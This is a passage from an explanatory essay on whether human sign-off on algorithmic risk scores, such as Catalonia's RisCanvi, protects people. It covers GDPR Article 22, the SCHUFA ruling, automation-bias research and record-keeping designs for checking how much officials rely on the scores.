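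According to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, a high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Catalan prisons may therefore have until then if RisCanvi's design doesn't change significantly.

### When a score counts as the decision

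The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

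The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because an institution could add an official who approves everything. European data-protection authorities have tried to close it with guidance that oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, which inform a decision without formally determining it.

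In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court noted the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's final step counted, because the lender might not be able to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

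The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process, but it doesn't set a limit on how much that person can rely on the score. Override rates are weak evidence of reliance, in court as in research, because a lender might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score either by following the score or because its staff reach the same conclusion from the applicant's income and debts. Records of what staff thought before they saw the score would help distinguish these cases.

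It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit. Article 22 doesn't cover prisons carrying out criminal sentences. They fall under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule on automated decisions.

### Does requiring oversight protect people?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the required oversight, such as spotting bad recommendations. He also argued that because the policies are written as if people can, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. Both the agency and the vendor can answer any criticism of the algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

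Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

Martínez Cristóbal reaches a similar conclusion about Spain, arguing that oversight gives algorithmic decisions an appearance of legality. His evidence that officials have given up their own judgement is weaker than his language suggests, because it relies heavily on low override rates. The Allegheny study also shows that people can sometimes catch errors. Green's proposal is compatible with that finding, since it only requires an agency to find out whether its own officials catch errors. The results from Allegheny and the German bank differ enough to make that requirement reasonable.

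The best case for keeping human review rests on more than accuracy. A person who loses a benefit may have evidence that neither the AI nor the first official saw, such as a letter that never reached the file. Someone has to be able to consider it and change the decision. That reviewer has new information, unlike an official who confirms a rating from the same data the AI used. Human review can also provide the reasons and the responsible person discussed earlier, which people need to contest a decision.

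Routine sign-off by an official can make an algorithm's rating harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi rating, because judges regard the decision as the prison administration's rather than the algorithm's. An institution could keep a strong right of appeal to a person and decide separately, based on the evidence, whether a person should approve every case beforehand.

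### Who takes the blame

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame for misreading the situation, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, when the valve was actually stuck open. An official who approves hundreds of ratings a week and cannot see how the AI produced them is in a similar position.

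Martínez Cristóbal argues that fear of blame also makes officials defer. If an official overrides a high rating and the inmate commits a crime on release, they have to explain why they ignored the system. If they follow a low rating and the same thing happens, they can call it a statistical error. This is in some tension with Elish's account, in which the person takes the blame for the machine's failure. Both can happen in the same institution, but the official's decision depends on which mistake would have worse consequences for them.

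Suppose a wrong override brings an official five times as much blame as a wrong confirmation. To minimise expected blame, the official should override only when more than five-sixths (83 percent) sure that the AI is wrong. An official who is 75 percent sure will therefore confirm a rating they expect to be wrong. Training them to spot errors would do little to change this. The radiologists who ordered slightly more unneeded scans when the AI's result stayed on file may have been responding to a milder version of the same pressure.

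The prospect of blame can also reduce errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to simulated flight tasks to test whether people make fewer errors when they expect to justify their performance. Participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers concluded that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, while commission errors came from ignoring other information and believing that the automated aid had better judgement.

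An institution should therefore be careful about what it holds officials accountable for. Officials who must account for their accuracy have a reason to check the AI's advice, but if they have to justify only their overrides, they have a reason to agree with it. Daily targets for closing files probably also discourage checking. The experiment was a simulation with nothing serious at stake, so it can't show whether accountability still helps when a mistake could end someone's career.

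### Records that make approval meaningful

The simplest improvement is to record and lock the official's judgement before the AI's rating appears. Even if judging first does little to improve the final decision, as in the Agudo experiments, the record shows what the rating changed. Suppose officials agree with an AI on 97 percent of files after seeing its rating. If their first judgements already agreed on 95 percent, the AI changed little. If they agreed on only 75 percent, officials switched to the AI's view on at least 22 percent of files, and the institution knows which ones to re-examine.

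Those files still need a standard for deciding which answers were right, because many outcomes take years to appear or never do. A panel that sees neither the AI's rating nor the first official's answer could assess a sample. Comparing the panel's answers with the officials' would show how often officials changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one.

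Institutions often ask for written reasons only when an official disagrees, as the Spanish police do. This leaves no record of why officials accepted the ratings that turned out to be wrong. Asking officials for evidence whether they agree or disagree would fix that, but it would take time on every file, and officials might soon paste in the same sentence or have an AI write it. Requiring a reference to a specific document in the file would make that a little harder. An institution with many files could ask for reasons on a random sample of agreements, as long as officials learned which files were sampled only after deciding.

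A second approval can have the same one-sided effect. Allegheny County required a supervisor to approve decisions not to investigate flagged cases, but not decisions to follow the flag. That may be sensible where missing an abused child is much worse than an unnecessary visit, but it does not catch AI errors that officials accept. If officials override 32 ratings in 1,000, a supervisor who reviews only overrides will see none of the errors among the other 968. If one in ten of those accepted ratings is wrong, also reviewing a random 50 of them would uncover about five errors, provided that the supervisor judges each file before seeing the rating.

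All of these records are made after the system is in use. Green's proposal would require evidence beforehand, and the experiments described in earlier sections suggest what to measure. Testing the AI alone can't show whether officials catch its errors, so the institution would give its own officials past cases with known answers, some without the AI and some with it, in the workflow it plans to use. It would then report their accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

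The main difficulty is finding enough errors. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often officials reject wrong advice, an institution needs about 100 independent judgements of wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, that takes about 2,000 judgements of ordinary files. Adding known errors, as described earlier, would shorten the test but could make officials more alert than usual, so the result would probably somewhat overstate how often they reject wrong advice. The institution could later check the result against the errors it finds in its samples of real decisions, and repeat the test whenever it replaces the AI or changes the screen.
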